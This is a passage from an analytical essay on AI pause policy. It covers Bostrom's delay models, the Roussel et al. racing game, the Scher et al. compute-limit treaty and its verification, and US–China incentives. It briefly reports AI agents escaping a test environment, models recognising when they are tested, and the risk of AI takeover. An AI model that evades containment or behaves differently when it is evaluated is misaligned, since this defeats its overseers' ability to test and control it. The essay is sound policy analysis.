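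In a more useful version of the model, safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so the expected loss from waiting is also 2 points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so the best wait in the model is only about eight months, when the risk would still be nearly 19%. If the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be 9.4 years.

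The case for a short wait depends heavily on the promise of 1,400 years of life. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. The case also depends on counting only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best for them if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. Häggström calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Many people who would accept risky surgery for themselves would object to someone else imposing such a risk on all of humanity.

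Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, so he usually favours building it quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. This requires a laboratory that can safely contain and test a superintelligence. Laboratories already struggle with both tasks. OpenAI couldn't keep much weaker agents inside a test environment in July 2026, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

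### Two states that can race or pause

Neither model includes a rival. Roussel and colleagues use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to ask when two competing states would each choose to pause. In their model, a state that races builds faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. A state that pauses takes full precautions and causes no catastrophe if it wins.

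The outcome depends on how far ahead one state is, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper measures how bad a catastrophe would be, *C*, relative to the value of a safe win. If *C* is 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

The table shows one case from the paper's appendix, in which the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and uncertainty is moderate (σ = 0.2 in the paper's notation).

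| Your state | Rival | Chance that you win | Chance of catastrophe | Your average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 68% | 10% | 0.58 − 0.10*C* |
| Pauses | Races | 32% | 10% | 0.32 − 0.10*C* |
| Races | Races | 50% | 15% | 0.43 − 0.15*C* |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing when *C* is above about 0.76. If its rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 2.2. These thresholds produce three of the paper's four "worlds". In Preemption, *C* is below 0.76 and both states race. In Safe Harmony, *C* is above 2.2 and each state pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, *C* is between the two thresholds and each state pauses if it expects the other to.

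The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose its lead gives it a 73% chance of winning when both follow the same policy. The leader then prefers to pause once *C* is above about 0.70, but the state behind keeps racing until *C* reaches about 1.57, because a cautious leader is easier to overtake.

The model assumes that a pausing state can still win, as it does 32% of the time in the table. Under that assumption, it seems to imply that a country should pause even if its rival doesn't, since extinction is surely more than 2.2 times as bad as winning is good. But if the country really stopped building, its rival would be certain to win and the risk of catastrophe would stay at 15%. Racing against a racing rival would then be better however large *C* is.

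A mutual halt could still suit both states. If each still valued it at 0.5, neither would gain by breaking it once *C* was above about 2.3. So with real halts, the states are in something like the Trust world, and each needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They treat the race as a single decision by two states, and expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain. States also act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the actual risk. They argue that perceived risk is rising, but they rely mostly on polls, expert statements and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what a government would give up. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

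### What a treaty would forbid

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is mostly a system for producing that evidence. The United States and China would lead it and then bring in other countries. The treaty would limit how many operations a developer may use to train a model, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can find and count.

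Owners could keep no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored buildings. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size would take five years to reach the treaty's upper limit:

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
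| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | More than 5 years |

Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how people were using the chips.

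The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods for general models. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect secret work. People could keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. Members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then act to disrupt the violator's project. Scher and colleagues don't spell out that last step, which would be extremely dangerous if the violator had nuclear weapons.

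The treaty's proponents admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could misuse the powers it grants.

### Computing limits and better algorithms

A limit on training operations gets weaker as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) compares models' capabilities with the computing used to train them, and estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 after about 2.6 years and 10^22 after about 5.1 years. Someone with a 16-chip cluster could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days without needing permission.

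Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which lengthens those periods to 4.2 and 8.4 years. A single discovery could also use up much of that time at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. But some improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a small secret project might gain less than these averages.

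Anthropic has since shown that the starting point is lower than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, he also thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding that number in any one run. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments.

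These figures undermine David Sacks's complaint that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is only a hundredth of the training compute leading models use, because it is more than a tenth of what most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that relying only on the 10^26 threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

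*backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on counting computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only *most* released models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov is right, and a limit of 10^24 would still stop any run close to 10^26. But unless the treaty's research ban works, that limit will allow models like today's in perhaps two or three years.

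The research ban is much harder to check than the limit on chips, because a better algorithm can fit in an email. Scher and colleagues hoped to stop development before AI could do a large part of AI research itself. They warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control how people used them as well as how companies trained new ones. AI already does enough of that research to speed up Anthropic's progress, so a treaty signed now would have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research. That would require monitoring what the chips are computing as well as where they are.

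As an alternative to limiting operations, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, the average error when a model predicts text. Kaplan considers loss a good research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, because it doesn't measure what models later learn from reinforcement learning. In his example, reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of general ability (149 against 137). A limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Operations are also a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can estimate them from chips and electricity without trusting the developer's account of its model.

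In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the experiments that produce better algorithms. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, outside auditors would check, and only a fixed share could go towards making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more lasting.

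### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Max Hodak exaggerates when he says that enforcing Hendrycks's proposed pause would take a surveillance state, at least if the treaty began soon. Inspectors would watch data centres, chip factories and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Most people's lives would hardly change, although the researchers would lose a freedom that scientists rightly value.

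Even so, inspectors would have to be very thorough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If inspectors missed one chip in a thousand, somebody could collect those 20,000 chips in one place and use them to perform 10^24 operations in less than two days, or 10^26 in about five months. A cluster that large is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, but a state could try to disguise it as a military site.

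Hodak's objection becomes stronger with time. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those computers would be wrong and might be impossible, but they argue that the current path is a greater threat to freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of it. They may be right, but a government with lasting powers to inspect computers and question scientists could also abuse those powers, so a treaty would need to limit them from the start.

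### What happens when a halt ends

Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause. Developers would then make a sudden leap when it ended, and nobody would have had the chance to adapt to the systems in between. For example, if the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, developers would end up with 32 times as many chips. If algorithms also improved by only half a year's worth in total, or about 2.4 times at a rate of sixfold a year, developers would have about 78 times as much effective computing power as before the halt.

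Governments could avoid most of this leap by raising the limit gradually, for example from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 and then to 10^25, with a period of study after each step. The extra chips would be dangerous mainly if the treaty collapsed, since everyone would then start building at once. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips, which might force a country that broke the treaty to spend a decade rebuilding. They decided against it because they want people to keep using current AI. Any halt that leaves current models on sale, as Hendrycks's would, has the same weakness, because it gives companies a reason to keep buying chips.

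The risk that AI capabilities will leap suddenly after a halt is a good reason to plan how the halt will end before it begins. It is a weaker reason to reject a halt, because companies are also adding chips and improving algorithms very quickly without one.

### The United States and China

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the researchers expect the next competitor to take a couple of years. These estimates date from 2025 and are for reaching the frontier, not building superintelligence. They still show why almost every serious proposal for a halt depends on an agreement between the two governments.

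Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to stop AI development. The American plan for AI published in July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and the White House accord of September 2026 does not limit the speed of training. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but the next month its State Council published a plan to spread AI throughout the economy. Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In May 2026 Roussel and colleagues still described relations between the two countries as mostly competitive.

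In the racing model, the country behind has a stronger reason to race while it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely or bearable. Critics of a halt often treat this as proof that China would cheat, but the incentive depends on how China sees the risk. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI would also have a reason to want an agreement, especially one that ended the American lead. The United States would be giving up more, so American reluctance may be at least as great an obstacle.

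Scher and colleagues would start with smaller steps, such as sharing information and making AI projects more transparent, and work up to the full treaty. The two governments could begin counting chips without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Counting would keep a halt possible. Each year without it, inspectors would have more chips to find, and each chip would become more useful to someone who wants to cheat. Supporters of a halt can best answer Bostrom's advice to build first and pause later by arguing that nobody may be able to enforce the pause by then.
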